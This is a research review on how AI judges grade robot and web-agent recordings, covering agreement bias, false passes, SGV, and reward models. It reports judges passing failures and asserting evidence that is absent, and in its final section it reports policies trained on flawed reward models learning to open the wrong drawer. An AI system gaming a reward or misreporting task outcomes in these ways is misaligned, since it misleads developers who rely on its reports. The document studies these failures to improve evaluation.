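A robot arm can succeed at putting an apple in a bowl even if it drops the apple twice on the way. In *RoboGrade*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues (2026) tried to capture the difference between clean and messy successes with a quality score from 0 to 5. Their benchmark has 2,301 recordings of real robots from 23 sources, including two-armed and humanoid robots. In 39% of the successful runs, the robot caused some harm, had to retry a step, or both.

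The score is calculated as follows:

```
score = base − harm − retries − unrecoverable

base            5 if the task is complete,
                otherwise 4 × share of milestones achieved
harm            0 for none, 0.5 for minor, 2 for severe (worst event only)
retries         0 for none, 0.5 for one or two, 1 for three or more
unrecoverable   1 if the robot failed and could no longer finish, otherwise 0
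```

The result can't fall below 0, or below 1 if the robot completed the task or at least one milestone. Suppose the apple task has two milestones, picking up the apple and leaving it in the bowl:

| Run | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The apple goes straight into the bowl | 5 | 5 |
| The arm drops the apple on the table, picks it up again and delivers it | 5 − 0.5 − 0.5 | 4 |
| The arm delivers the apple but knocks the pear onto the floor | 5 − 2 | 3 |
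| The arm drops the apple within reach and stops | 4 × 1/2 − 0.5 | 1.5 |
| The arm drops the apple on the floor, out of reach | 4 × 1/2 − 2 − 1 = −1, raised to the minimum | 1 |

These weights are a judgement about what matters. A failed run that did no harm and reached four of five milestones would score 3.2, more than the successful run that knocked the pear onto the floor. Some people would rank them the other way, and a hospital and a warehouse might reasonably choose different penalties.

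To check the weights, two people who hadn't helped choose them compared 200 pairs of runs. The score matched their preferences 80% of the time on average, and they agreed with each other 88% of the time. The score was better at separating successes from failures than at ranking failures. On pairs from RoboArena, a project in which people compare robot policies, it matched the evaluators' preferences on 91% of pairs with one success and one failure. When both runs had failed and the evaluator preferred one, the score matched that preference only 45% of the time. Evaluators sometimes gave credit for an early action, such as reaching for the right object, that wasn't enough to complete a milestone.

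Eleven models then tried to judge the parts of the score from video. Each received the instruction, the list of milestones and every available camera view. These are the balanced accuracies, in percent, of five of them:

| Judge | Task complete | Milestones | Harm | Retries | Recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.7 | 85.8 | 57.1 | 58.4 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8 | 85.0 | 54.7 | 50.8 | 64.5 |
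| Qwen 3.8-27B | 84.2 | 81.6 | 51.9 | 52.8 | 59.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 74.4 | 75.3 | 42.4 | 42.1 | 52.2 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 51.1 | 47.3 | 34.2 | 31.0 | 15.1 |

The 57.1% in the harm column is well above chance, since guessing among the three possible answers (none, minor or severe) would score about 33%. Some of the errors are timing errors, because a judge usually had to place each harmful event or retry within three seconds of the reference, or its answer for that recording counted as wrong.

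Even so, accuracy is low on the recordings that matter most. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly judged more than 93% of recordings without harm and more than 93% of those without retries, but only 34.1% of those with severe harm and 34.1% of those with three or more retries. A developer using it to find runs in which a robot broke something would miss many of them.

Recoverability was hard to judge for a different reason. The question applies only to failed runs, so a judge that mistakes a failure for a success can't get it right. Claude Opus 5.5's balanced accuracy on this question was 65.3% across all failures and 86.7% on the failures it recognised, though those may also have been the easier cases. A vote among five judges raised the accuracy across all failures to 72.9%, but scored lower than Claude Opus 5.5 alone on completion, harm and retries.

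The reference labels also contain errors. GPT-6.1 Sol drafted all of them, and people reviewed half of the recordings. Among the 756 recordings that the software had flagged as doubtful, reviewers kept the draft's answer on completion 73% of the time and on harm 82% of the time. They also checked 400 recordings that the software hadn't flagged, and left 90% of those unchanged. If the 1,145 unreviewed recordings are similar to those 400, about 115 of them have at least one label that a person would have changed. The reviewers could see the drafts, which may have made them more likely to agree. Navasardyan and colleagues kept OpenAI's models out of the comparison because they might share GPT-6.1 Sol's tendencies, but a correct answer from another company's judge could still be marked wrong where the draft was mistaken.

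### Why the scores differ

Gemma 4 31B scored about the same on RoboGrade (74.4%) and FailBench (0.75). The two benchmarks are therefore probably about equally hard for a given model, at least for judging success, and RoboGrade's higher top score (90%, against 77% on FailBench) mostly reflects newer models. GPT-5's intermediate result in *OSCAR* (2026) fits this pattern. It matched the human label on 78 of 100 real recordings from RoboArena, half of them successes, while the older GPT-4o scored 0.73 on FailBench's RoboArena recordings.

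GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored below 80% on the unfamiliar setups in Chen's test, and the age of the models doesn't explain this. Familiarity can explain only part of it. Training raised RoboJev's score 7 points above its base model's on the SO-101 and lowered it by 1 point elsewhere, but GPT-6 Astra, which hadn't had that training, also scored 15 points lower on the unfamiliar setups than on the SO-101. The unfamiliar recordings must be inherently harder to judge.

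The difficulty probably comes partly from what the judge could see. Chen's unfamiliar set and one of FailBench's sources both come from recordings that Robometer's developers held back from its training. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.83 on FailBench's 120 recordings, better than the much newer GPT-6 Astra did on Chen's 459. For FailBench, Navasardyan and colleagues left out partly completed attempts, duplicate wrist-camera videos and a setup with a moving camera, and reviewed the recordings by hand. They also gave their judges more than four frames. Chen's test on public clips was made easier in a similar way, because RoboJev's 93% accuracy excludes the 65 unclear clips. If RoboJev had been right about half of those, its accuracy on all 200 clips would have been about 79%.

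A judge's accuracy can depend even more on the question it is asked than on the recordings it sees. When Leng and colleagues asked models to score whole attempts, GPT-6 Astra ranked them by quality better than any other model. But when they asked models to label every half-second of 40 recordings as normal, suboptimal or a failure, GPT-6 Astra found none of the failure steps. Flora-Rewarder found 53%, although it also labelled about 11% of the normal steps as failures. GPT-6 Astra did nearly as well as Flora-Rewarder at finding bad actions in general. In one example, both models described a part falling, but only Flora-Rewarder labelled it a failure. The benchmark is NVIDIA's own, so its line between "suboptimal" and "failure" probably resembles the one Flora-Rewarder learned. A developer who wants to cut the moment of failure out of a recording would need to test a judge on that task, because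 a good score on whole attempts is weak evidence of a good score there.

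## Why judges pass failed attempts, and what reduces it

A judge can give the verdict "success" even when a robot arm drops the apple beside the bowl. Sometimes the recording doesn't show clearly what happened, but a judge can also lean towards approval when the evidence is clear. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) named this tendency agreement bias in *Let's Think in Two Steps*. Their main evidence comes from judges' verdicts on roughly 1,300 recordings of AI agents using websites and desktop computers. Only one small experiment involves a robot arm, and it is simulated.

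### Agreement bias on web and desktop tasks

The web tasks come from VisualWebArena, a benchmark in which an agent shops or posts on copies of real websites. The desktop tasks come from OSWorld, in which an agent uses office and media programs. The agents succeeded on 47% of the web tasks and 22% of the desktop tasks. Each judge received the task and the full series of screenshots and actions, then answered "success", "partial success" or "failure". Only "success" counted as a pass.

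The reference was each benchmark's own script. Andrade and colleagues first corrected errors in the web scripts, which raised the scripts' agreement with human labels from 85% to 98% on a separate set of recordings.

| Judge | True positive rate | True negative rate | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% | 40% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93% | 51% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 55% | 0.27 |
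| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 64% | 0.19 |
| o4-mini | 88% | 71% | 0.11 |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 78% | 0.08 |

If these rates held for a robot, Gemini 2.5 Flash would pass 45 of every 100 failed attempts at the apple task. In one web example, an agent was asked to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. It searched, clicked the first result and put it in the basket, without comparing prices or checking out. The judge passed the run and wrote a justification.

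The last column of the table is one of two measures of the lean. Both start from the difference between the judge's verdict and the script's:

```
d_i    =  verdict_i − script_i        (success = 1, failure = 0)
bias   =  (d_1 + d_2 + ... + d_n) / n
dSkew  =  1 − Σ|d_i − d_j| / Σ|d_i + d_j|     summed over all pairs i, j
```

Suppose a judge grades ten apple attempts. It passes three failures, rejects one success and gets the other six right. Its bias is (3 − 1)/10 = 0.2, and its dSkew is 0.12. With two errors of each kind, both measures would be 0, although the judge would be wrong just as often. The sign of the bias shows whether the judge is too lenient or too strict. dSkew can't fall below 0, so it shows only how lopsided the errors are. The bias also depends on the mix of runs. About 60% of these runs were failures, so even a judge with equal error rates on successes and failures would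 have a slightly positive bias. The true positive and true negative rates are a better guide to how the judge performs.

Failures by stronger agents were harder to catch. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 63% of the failures of two weaker web agents, built on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, but only 47% of the failures of an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash itself. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the same pattern as a judge, recognising 42% of the GPT-4o agent's failures and 28% of the Gemini 2.5 Flash agent's, so a judge's preference for its own kind of behaviour can't fully explain the gap. A stronger agent probably fails in ways that look more like success. As a robot's policy improves, its typical failure may likewise change from dropping an apple on the floor to leaving it balanced on the rim of the bowl.

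GPT-5 had the highest true negative rate in the test, but it still passed more than a fifth of the failed attempts. All of these judges are at least a year old, so current models may well do better.

### Why voting doesn't remove the bias

Voting corrects random errors, so it helps only where most of a judge's answers are right. Andrade and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge each web run eight times. Its verdicts were right 91% of the time on successful runs and 48% of the time on failed runs.

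A judge with an average true negative rate near 50% may be usually right about some failed runs and usually wrong about others. Suppose half of the failed apple attempts are obvious and the judge gets each of these right 90% of the time, while the other half are subtle and it gets each of these right 10% of the time. Its true negative rate is 50%. If the developer takes the majority of nine independent verdicts on each attempt, the judge will be right about nearly all of the obvious failures and wrong about nearly all of the subtle ones. Voting makes the verdicts more consistent, but the true negative rate is still 50%.

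The results fit this explanation. Taking the most common of eight verdicts changed the true negative rate from 47% to 48% on web tasks and from 63% to 62% on desktop tasks.

A developer with labelled runs can improve on a simple majority vote by using the share of "success" verdicts as a score and choosing a stricter cut-off. Six "success" verdicts out of eight, for example, give a score of 0.75. Andrade and colleagues fitted such a correction on 605 web runs with known outcomes and tested it on the rest. The true negative rate rose from 40% to 68%, but the true positive rate fell from 93% to 77%. The method requires eight verdicts per run and several hundred correct labels from the same kind of task.

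Asking the judge to write a confidence score worked much worse. About 74% of the scores fell in the top tenth of the scale, so no cut-off could separate successes from failures among them. The same correction raised the true negative rate only from 37% to 40%.

### How the answer options matter

The choice of labels also affects how many failures a judge passes. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a true negative rate of 47% on the web tasks when "partial success" was a third option, and 36% when the only options were "success" and "failure". The difference was smaller on the desktop tasks, where the rates were 63% and 61%.

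Suppose the arm carries the apple to the bowl but drops it just outside. Judges that could answer only "success" or "failure" tended to pass such attempts. With a third option, a judge can answer "partial success", which the software counts as a failure. Adding this option can therefore reduce false passes even if the final verdict has only two values. Finer scales brought no clear further benefit.

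Offering an "uncertain" option helped less than one might expect, because the judges rarely chose it, even for ambiguous runs. This is a problem for any checklist that relies on a "not observable" mark. The checklist still needs that option, but the developer also needs to test whether the judge uses it, for example with recordings that end before the apple lands.

Several other changes had little effect on the web tasks. The true negative rate was 53% with a detailed rubric written for the benchmark, 44% with access to web search, and 55% when the model reasoned at length before answering. Andrade and colleagues also tried 28 scoring templates, some with reworded or reordered criteria, and the verdicts remained concentrated at the favourable end.

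The researchers suggest two causes of the bias, but their experiments don't test either directly. Training on human ratings may have rewarded answers that please people over answers that are true. A model may also be able to describe what a successful run should look like but fail to use that information when judging a finished run.

### Writing down expectations first

Their remedy, Self-Grounded Verification (SGV), is based on the second idea. It splits the judgement into two calls to the model:

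1. **Expectations.** The model receives the task and the opening observation, such as the first screenshot, but nothing that the agent did. It writes a general description of how such a task is normally done.
2. **Verdict.** The model receives the task, the full trace and its own description. It reasons about the run and gives a verdict.

For the apple task, the first call would include an image of the table before the arm moves. The model might write that the gripper should close around the apple, lift it and release it inside the bowl, leaving the apple in the bowl and the gripper clear of it. The second call adds the recording. If the final frame shows an empty bowl, the judge can check it against the written description, which says the apple should be there.

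In the formulas below, `q` is the task, `s0` is the first observation, `τ` is the full trace and `C` is the instructions to the judge. The symbol `~` means the model samples its text from the probability distribution on the right.

```
ordinary judge     y ~ P( y | q, τ, C )

SGV, first call    k ~ P( k | q, s0, C )
SGV, second call   y ~ P( y | q, τ, C, k )

reward  r = h(y)
```

Here `k` is the written description and `y` is the judge's answer, which `h` converts to 1 for "success" and 0 for the other two labels. The model writes one token at a time, so each `P` is a product of token probabilities, each of which depends on the tokens before it. The first call doesn't include `τ`, so the agent's behaviour can't influence the expectations.

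Andrade and colleagues tested this point by adding the parts of the method one at a time, with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the web tasks:

| Version | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge | 90% | 47% |
| Expectations and verdict in one answer, with the trace already present | 90% | 49% |
| Two separate calls, same instructions to the judge | 85% | 67% |
| Two separate calls, special instructions for the first | 84% | 71% |

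Having the model write expectations made almost no difference when it could already see the trace. Most of the gain came from writing them without the trace. Andrade and colleagues explain that a model that sees the trace tends to write expectations that match what the agent did. If the arm let go of the apple near the bowl, the model might write "the arm carries the apple to the bowl and lets go", which the failed run satisfies.

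The quality of the description mattered less than its timing. The true negative rate was 69% when a smaller model wrote the description and 68% with random noise added to the text. Combining descriptions from three different models gave the highest rate in that series, 76%.

### What the method gains and what it costs

SGV raised the true negative rate of every judge in the main comparison. The weakest judges in this table gained the most:

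| Judge | True negative rate with SGV | Gain in points | Loss in true positive rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 65% | 25 | 4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 70% | 19 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76% | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 14 | 3 |
| o4-mini | 82% | 11 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 9 | 1 |

The last column shows the drawback of a stricter judge, which is that it also rejects more real successes. Whether SGV is worthwhile depends on how often the policy succeeds. Suppose Gemini 2.5 Flash's rates held for the apple task. If only 20 of 100 attempts succeed, SGV would correct about 17 verdicts on failures and wrongly reject about one more success. If 90 succeed, it would correct two verdicts and wrongly reject five more successes. If a false pass and a false rejection do equal harm, SGV is worthwhile up to a success rate of about 78%. If a false pass does more harm, it remains worthwhile at higher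 success rates.

Some of the rejected successes are debatable. In one web task, the agent had to buy the cheapest product and bought the first search result. The script accepted this because the product was in fact the cheapest. The SGV judge rejected it because the agent had never confirmed that. Which verdict is better depends on whether the person cares about the result or how the agent reached it.

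Other rejections did harm. In one case, a user asked for an item from Ohio or Pennsylvania, and the agent found a valid answer. The judge rejected it and instructed the agent to find the cheapest item across both states, which the user hadn't requested. The agent couldn't return to the Ohio results and ran out of steps.

When the judge supervised web agents as they worked, it wrongly rejected a successful run in 7.4% of tasks, but only 0.8% of all tasks then ended in failure. The agent usually rechecked its answer and kept it. A wrong rejection may do more harm with a robot, because retrying the apple task means putting the gripper back into a bowl that already holds the apple.

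The expectations, like a list of subgoals, could lead the judge to reject an unusual method that works. To address this risk, the judge's instructions include a warning that the description may contain irrelevant information.

The method also can't correct a misread image, because correct expectations don't help if the judge misreads the evidence it compares them with. In one remaining false pass, both the web agent and the SGV judge miscounted the objects in a picture.

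### The test with a robot arm

The robot experiment used "tool hang", a task from the robomimic simulator in which a robot arm has to insert an L-shaped piece into a base and then hang a wrench on the piece. A diffusion policy, a network that generates movements by gradually refining random noise, controlled the arm.

Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the scene every 20 time steps. In the SGV version, it first used the opening image to predict how the scene should look at that point, then compared this prediction with the current image. If it judged that the run was off track, the policy generated a new sequence of movements.

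| Version | At least one part completed | Both parts completed | Replans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 68% | 24% | 88 |
| With an ordinary judge | 78% | 16% | 89 |
| With SGV | 72% | 32% | 96 |

Andrade and colleagues attribute the drop with the ordinary judge to agreement bias. The judge approved flawed states, so it rarely triggered a replan when the policy needed one.

That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The percentages come from 50 runs per version, so the arm completed both parts in 12, 8 and 16 runs. A gap of four runs, such as the fall from 12 to 8 or the rise from 12 to 16, could easily be chance. The replan counts also suggest that the fall may be mostly noise, because a judge that hardly ever intervened should have left the policy's success rate about where it was.

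The same comparison on the 910 web tasks is more convincing. The agent succeeded on 45% of them alone, 46% with feedback from an ordinary judge, and 54% with feedback from an SGV judge. For robots, Andrade and colleagues report completion rates but not how often the judge's verdicts were right. SGV is promising for robot judges, and a developer could try it by adding one call. Its effect on false passes still needs to be tested on robot recordings.

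### What a judge writes when it passes a failed attempt

Navasardyan and colleagues looked for the causes of wrong verdicts on robot recordings by reading the text that Gemma-4-31B wrote before its answers. They followed no fixed procedure, examined a small share of the errors, and say their findings have no statistical support. The examples are still useful because they show several ways to reach the same wrong answer.

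In some recordings, the model raised the right doubt and then passed the failed attempt anyway. After a failed attempt to stack objects, it wrote "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." In another recording, a toy lay at the mouth of a drawer. The model asked whether the toy was in the drawer or just at it, never answered the question, and passed the attempt. Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that the model requires proof of failure. Normally, a run should pass only if the evidence shows that it meets the criterion.

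In another case, a robot has to put an apple in a bowl. The apple falls from the gripper about 63 seconds into the recording, and the bowl is empty in every later frame. In a step where the model was supposed to verify its answer, it wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside the bowl.

The model also passed attempts based on the approach instead of the result. It labeled a bolt as inserted when the arm had carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. In other recordings, it passed attempts that couldn't have succeeded, because the bowl was upside down throughout or a knife lay across the opening. In the grape-picking attempt described earlier, it relied on the one camera view that suggested success and didn't reconcile it with the other two.

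These mistakes probably need different remedies. Written expectations might help with the half-turned bolt, since they would specify that the bolt ends up fully inserted. They would do little when the judge reports an apple that isn't there. A closer crop of the bowl or a second camera seems more promising for that mistake, though cropping improved results only modestly across the whole benchmark.

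Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters when its verdict was wrong and 1,464 when it was right, so too little reasoning on hard recordings doesn't explain the errors. More reasoning could still help, because ambiguous recordings lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes. Andrade and colleagues tested this by varying the amount of reasoning on the same recordings of the web and desktop tasks. When the models reasoned at length, Gemini 2.5 Flash's true negative rate rose from 55% to 64%, but Qwen3-235B's rose only from 51% to 53%.

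Another option is to have the judge look for evidence against success. *SVSR* (2026) compares direct reasoning with proof by contradiction as ways for a model to check answers to questions about images. Direct checking was more accurate overall but leaned strongly towards confirming the answer, while checking by contradiction gave more balanced results. In the apple example, a judge using contradiction might assume that the apple is in the bowl and search the final frames for anything that conflicts with this. The experiments didn't involve robots, so the method would need testing on robot tasks.

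### Judges that lean towards failure

Not all robot judges have agreement bias. Two specialist failure detectors, RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B, label nearly every attempt a failure, so almost all their errors are successful attempts that they rejected. Of the attempts that at least one of them misjudged, 82% were misjudged by both.

General-purpose models can be too strict as well. Navasardyan and colleagues don't give an overall split between passed failures and rejected successes for each judge, but their figures allow a rough estimate. RoboFAC-7B made about 980 errors, nearly all of them on successes. Any error that another judge shares with it is therefore very likely a rejected success. The rate in this calculation is each judge's shared-error rate with RoboFAC-7B:

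```
shared errors  =  rate / (1 + rate) × (errors of judge 1 + errors of judge 2)

Gemini 3 Flash   0.11 / 1.11 × (980 + 570)  ≈  150 of its 570 errors
Gemma-4-31B      0.28 / 1.28 × (980 + 530)  ≈  330 of its 530 errors
```

By this estimate, about three quarters of Gemini 3 Flash's errors were passed failures, consistent with agreement bias, but roughly 60% of Gemma's errors were rejected successes. This fits the results on the 30 failed kitchen tasks, where Gemma caught far more failures than Gemini 3 Flash did. It also means the examples from Gemma's texts are less informative about its errors overall, because they show how it came to pass failures, which seems to have been its less common mistake.

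A judge's errors can even change direction from one source to another. The same calculation suggests that about three quarters of the errors made by RoboReward-8B, another specialist, were successful attempts that it rejected, but it passed all 30 of the failed kitchen tasks.

RoboJev's scores on unfamiliar setups were often too low, so a fixed threshold of 0.5 marks some successes as failures. Chen's training method may have contributed to the low scores. To create extra examples of failure, Chen cut successful recordings short and paired recordings with the wrong instructions. Some of the shortened recordings may still have shown a completed task, in which case RoboJev learned to reject successes. Chen acknowledges that the labels may contain such errors but didn't measure their effect on the scores.

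A developer therefore can't assume that a new judge is too lenient. A remedy that makes judges stricter, such as SGV, could cause a judge like Gemma to reject even more successful attempts. Measuring the true positive and true negative rates on a few dozen local recordings would show whether the judge is too lenient or too strict before anyone tries to correct it.

### When the wording of the instruction changes the verdict

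A judge can also pass a failed attempt because of how someone phrased the goal. "Put the apple in the bowl" and "place the apple inside the bowl" describe the same result, so a recording should get the same verdict for both. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 rewordings, about nine for each recording. The rewordings changed individual words, the grammar, or how the sentence described the action and its goal.

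Rewording alone could substantially change a judge's estimate of progress, and in some cases it changed the verdict from failure to success or the reverse. The effect grew as the new wording differed more from the original. Jeung and colleagues found the problem in both commercial and open models, and neither larger models nor explicit reasoning reliably reduced it.

Reward models trained on robot recordings were much more stable under rewording. But stability is useful only if the judge is also accurate. A judge that always outputs "failure" gives the same verdict for every wording, and RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B almost always output "failure". Chen didn't test whether rewording changes RoboJev's verdicts.

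Inputs other than the instruction can also have this effect. *GridWM-Judge*, a benchmark built on simple grid worlds, starts from the observation that judges' verdicts also change with the order of the evidence and the way the software draws the scene. It suggests that judges may not reliably track how each action changes the world. A judge that loses track of whether the gripper still holds the apple has to rely on other cues, possibly including the phrasing of the question.

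A developer can also easily test for this weakness by asking the judge the same question in several wordings, as in the voting method described earlier. If the verdict changes, the developer can send the recording to a person instead of accepting the majority answer.

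## What wrong verdicts do to robot evaluation and training

A developer wants to know which of two policies is better at putting the apple in the bowl. Policy A actually succeeds in 40% of attempts and policy B in 60%. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is 0.90 and its true negative rate (TNR) is 0.60.

### From error rates to a reported success rate

The reported successes are the real ones that the judge recognised plus the failures that it passed by mistake. If `s` is the true success rate, the reported rate `q` is:

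```
q = s × TPR + (1 − s) × (1 − TNR)

policy A   0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60
policy B   0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.54 + 0.16 = 0.70
```

Both policies look better than they are, and the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 10. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by TPR + TNR − 1, which is 0.5 here. The ranking is still right, and stays right as long as the judge is better than chance and has the same error rates for both policies.

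The errors do more harm if the developer keeps the approved runs as training examples. Out of 100 runs by policy A, the judge approves 60, of which only 36 are real successes, so 40% of the new policy's training examples would be failures. For policy B, the share would be 23%. For a policy that succeeds in only 10% of attempts, the judge would approve 45% of runs, and four in five of those would be failures. Weak policies therefore produce the worst training data, even though the judge is no more likely to approve a failed run from a weak policy than from a strong one.

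### Correcting the rate

A developer who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

```
s = (q + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

policy A   (0.60 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.50 = 0.40
policy B   (0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.50 = 0.60
```

The correction also increases random error. With 100 runs, policy A's reported rate of 60% has a standard error of about 5 points. Dividing by 0.5 doubles this to about 10 points, the same as if a person had labelled only 25 runs. Any error in the measured TPR and TNR adds to that. If TPR and TNR add to 1, as they do for a judge that always answers "success", the verdicts contain no information about the robot and the formula divides by zero.

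The problem is worse if the error rates differ between policies. Suppose policy B fails by dropping the apple far from the bowl, and the judge catches 80% of these failures. Policy A tends to leave the apple leaning against the outside of the bowl, and the judge catches only 40% of those failures. The reported success rates are now 72% for policy A and 62% for policy B, so policy A is ahead even though it is worse. Correcting both rates with the average TNR of 0.60 gives 64% and 44%, which widens the false lead from 10 points to 20.

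Differences like this are realistic. On web tasks, Andrade and colleagues found that judges missed a larger share of stronger agents' failures. So it is safer to label some runs from every policy in the comparison and calculate separate error rates for each.

### AutoEval

AutoEval (Zhou et al.) evaluates policies on a real robot arm around the clock. After each attempt, a fine-tuned VLM answers a question about the final image, such as "Is the drawer open?" A separate policy then resets the scene, and another classifier checks whether the reset worked. If several resets fail, the software messages a person. In one 24-hour test, the arm made about 850 attempts, and a person had to step in three times.

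Zhou and colleagues compared AutoEval with evaluations run by people. They used six policies and five tasks: opening a drawer, closing it, moving a toy eggplant into a sink or a basket, and folding a cloth. They ran each policy 50 times on each task with each method. The average Pearson correlation between the two sets of success rates was 0.942, where 1 means the paired rates lie exactly on a rising straight line.

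Each policy's ranking error was the largest difference in success rate between it and any rival that AutoEval put on the wrong side of it, or zero if there was none. These errors averaged 1.5 percentage points, so AutoEval mostly confused policies that were almost tied. A realistic simulator was less reliable. For example, it gave one policy a very low score for putting the eggplant in the sink, although the policy did well on the real robot.

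Reported success rates can be wrong even when they correlate highly with the true rates. In the formula above, `q` rises linearly with `s`. A judge with a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.60 for every policy would therefore have a correlation of 1 with the true rates, apart from chance variation, but it would report a 60% success rate for a policy that succeeds in 40% of attempts.

Navasardyan and colleagues point out that the comparison covers AutoEval as a whole, not the classifier alone. Errors from a strict classifier and from failed resets, for instance, could partly cancel out. Zhou and colleagues audited 50 attempts at putting the eggplant in the sink and found three that AutoEval had wrongly counted as successes. They trace these errors to failed resets. An eggplant left in the sink from the previous attempt makes the final image look like a success. If the other verdicts were right, these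 errors raised the policy's measured success rate by 6 percentage points.

### WorldGym

Researchers can also evaluate a policy without running the robot. *WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model that generates video of what a robot's movements would do. Starting from a single real image, the policy chooses movements, the world model generates the next frames, and the policy uses those frames to choose its next movements. GPT-4o then judges the video.

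Judging generated video adds another source of error, because the judge can correctly assess a video that misrepresents what the robot would do. The video may show an apple landing in a bowl when a real gripper would have dropped it. Navasardyan and colleagues note that WorldGym uses GPT-4o to judge generated video, although GPT-4o's balanced accuracy of 0.89 was measured on recordings of a real robot.

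Paper Notes' *WorldGym*, an online summary of the paper, gives the comparison with real robots. It covers three policies on 17 tasks, with ten attempts at each:

| Policy | Success on the real robot | Success in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1-X | 18.5% | 15.5% |
| Octo | 20.0% | 23.8% |
| OpenVLA | 70.6% | 67.4% |

The averages are close and the order is the same, although RT-1-X and Octo scored too similarly on the real robot for their order to mean much. Agreement is weaker on individual tasks, with a correlation of 0.78, so some of the errors must cancel out in the averages.

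An earlier version of the paper, *WorldGym* (2025), shows that errors can differ greatly between policies. It compared the world model with the LIBERO simulator, whose scripts supplied the true results. The world model underestimated OpenVLA's success rate on all four groups of tasks, by 16 to 31 percentage points. Averaged over the groups, OpenVLA succeeded in 67% of attempts in LIBERO and 42% in the world model. Adding a little random noise to OpenVLA's movements cut its true success rate to 9%, but the world model's estimate was 50%.

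The noisy policy therefore came out ahead of the one without noise. That estimate has a standard error of 15 points, so the lead could be due to chance, but the true gap of nearly 60 points was missing from the results. The paper attributes this to the world model's tendency to generate false successes when the movements are unlike those in its training data. No single pair of TPR and TNR values would fit both policies, so the correction above would not have helped.

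Better video can reduce these errors. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, Scardecchia and Yang (2026) changed how a world model compresses images, which raised the correlation with real-robot results by up to 0.45 at the same training budget. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* reports a correlation of 0.989 between its generated evaluations and RoboArena's real-robot leaderboard across eight policies. This is strong evidence that the generated evaluations rank the policies correctly, but not that they predict success rates accurately.

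### Turning verdicts into rewards

In reinforcement learning, a policy attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score called a reward, and software adjusts the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The simplest reward is the verdict itself. *World-Gymnast* (2026) trains policies in a video world model and uses GPT-4o's answer as the reward, with 1 for success and 0 for failure.

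*RoboReward* (2026) and *Robometer* (2026) instead present VLMs trained to score robot videos. *RoboReward* found that more accurate reward models produced better policies in simulation and on real robots. It also warns that even small reward errors can noticeably affect how much a policy improves. This is a concern for its own model, RoboReward-8B, which had a balanced accuracy of only 0.62 on FailBench.

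Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained policies on rewards from both models. For RoboReward-8B, they averaged the grades from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1:

```
reward = (average grade − 1) / 4

60% for grade 5, 30% for grade 4, 10% for grade 3
average grade = 3.0 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 4.5
reward = 3.5 / 4 = 0.875
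```

Robometer receives eight frames and the instruction, and estimates progress and the probability of success at each frame. Luo and colleagues used the success probability at the last frame as the reward. They also tried the method that Robometer's developers recommend, which subtracts 1 point at every time step, adds the estimated progress (from 0 to 1), and ends the attempt once the success probability passes 0.6. A robot that spends ten steps at an estimated progress of 0.5 loses 5 points, so it does best by quickly reaching a state that Robometer scores highly.

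### How training increased wrong-drawer failures

The main task in *CriticHack* is to open the middle drawer of a simulated cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counts as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. The simulator's record of the drawers' positions determines the outcome, so the reward model's mistakes can't affect the measurement.

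Luo and colleagues started from a diffusion policy that had learned from demonstrations. It succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. They trained copies of it for 5,040 attempts each. As a control, they trained others in the same way on the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. These are the changes in percentage points:

| Reward | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
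|---|---|---|
| Robometer, success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, recommended method | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measurement | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Each figure has a 95% margin of error of 3 to 5 points, so the last one is consistent with no change. Both outcomes increased in all five training runs that used Robometer's success probability as the reward. Since the starting policy, task and training method were the same, the reward must have caused the extra wrong-drawer failures.

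Robometer's scores seem to reflect whether the robot did the right kind of action, but not whether it opened the drawer named in the instruction. When Luo and colleagues rescored recordings with the instruction "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while attempts that had opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. With the instruction "pick up the cup", nearly every attempt scored close to 0.

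The same thing happened on a physical robot. Luo and colleagues built a full-size copy of the simulated scene and ran the policies on a Franka arm without further training. Each row covers 120 attempts, and each trained row combines three training runs:

| Policy | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
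| Trained on the simulator's measurement | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer 14 percentage points more often than those trained on the simulator's measurement, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points. The two groups' success rates were too close to tell apart.

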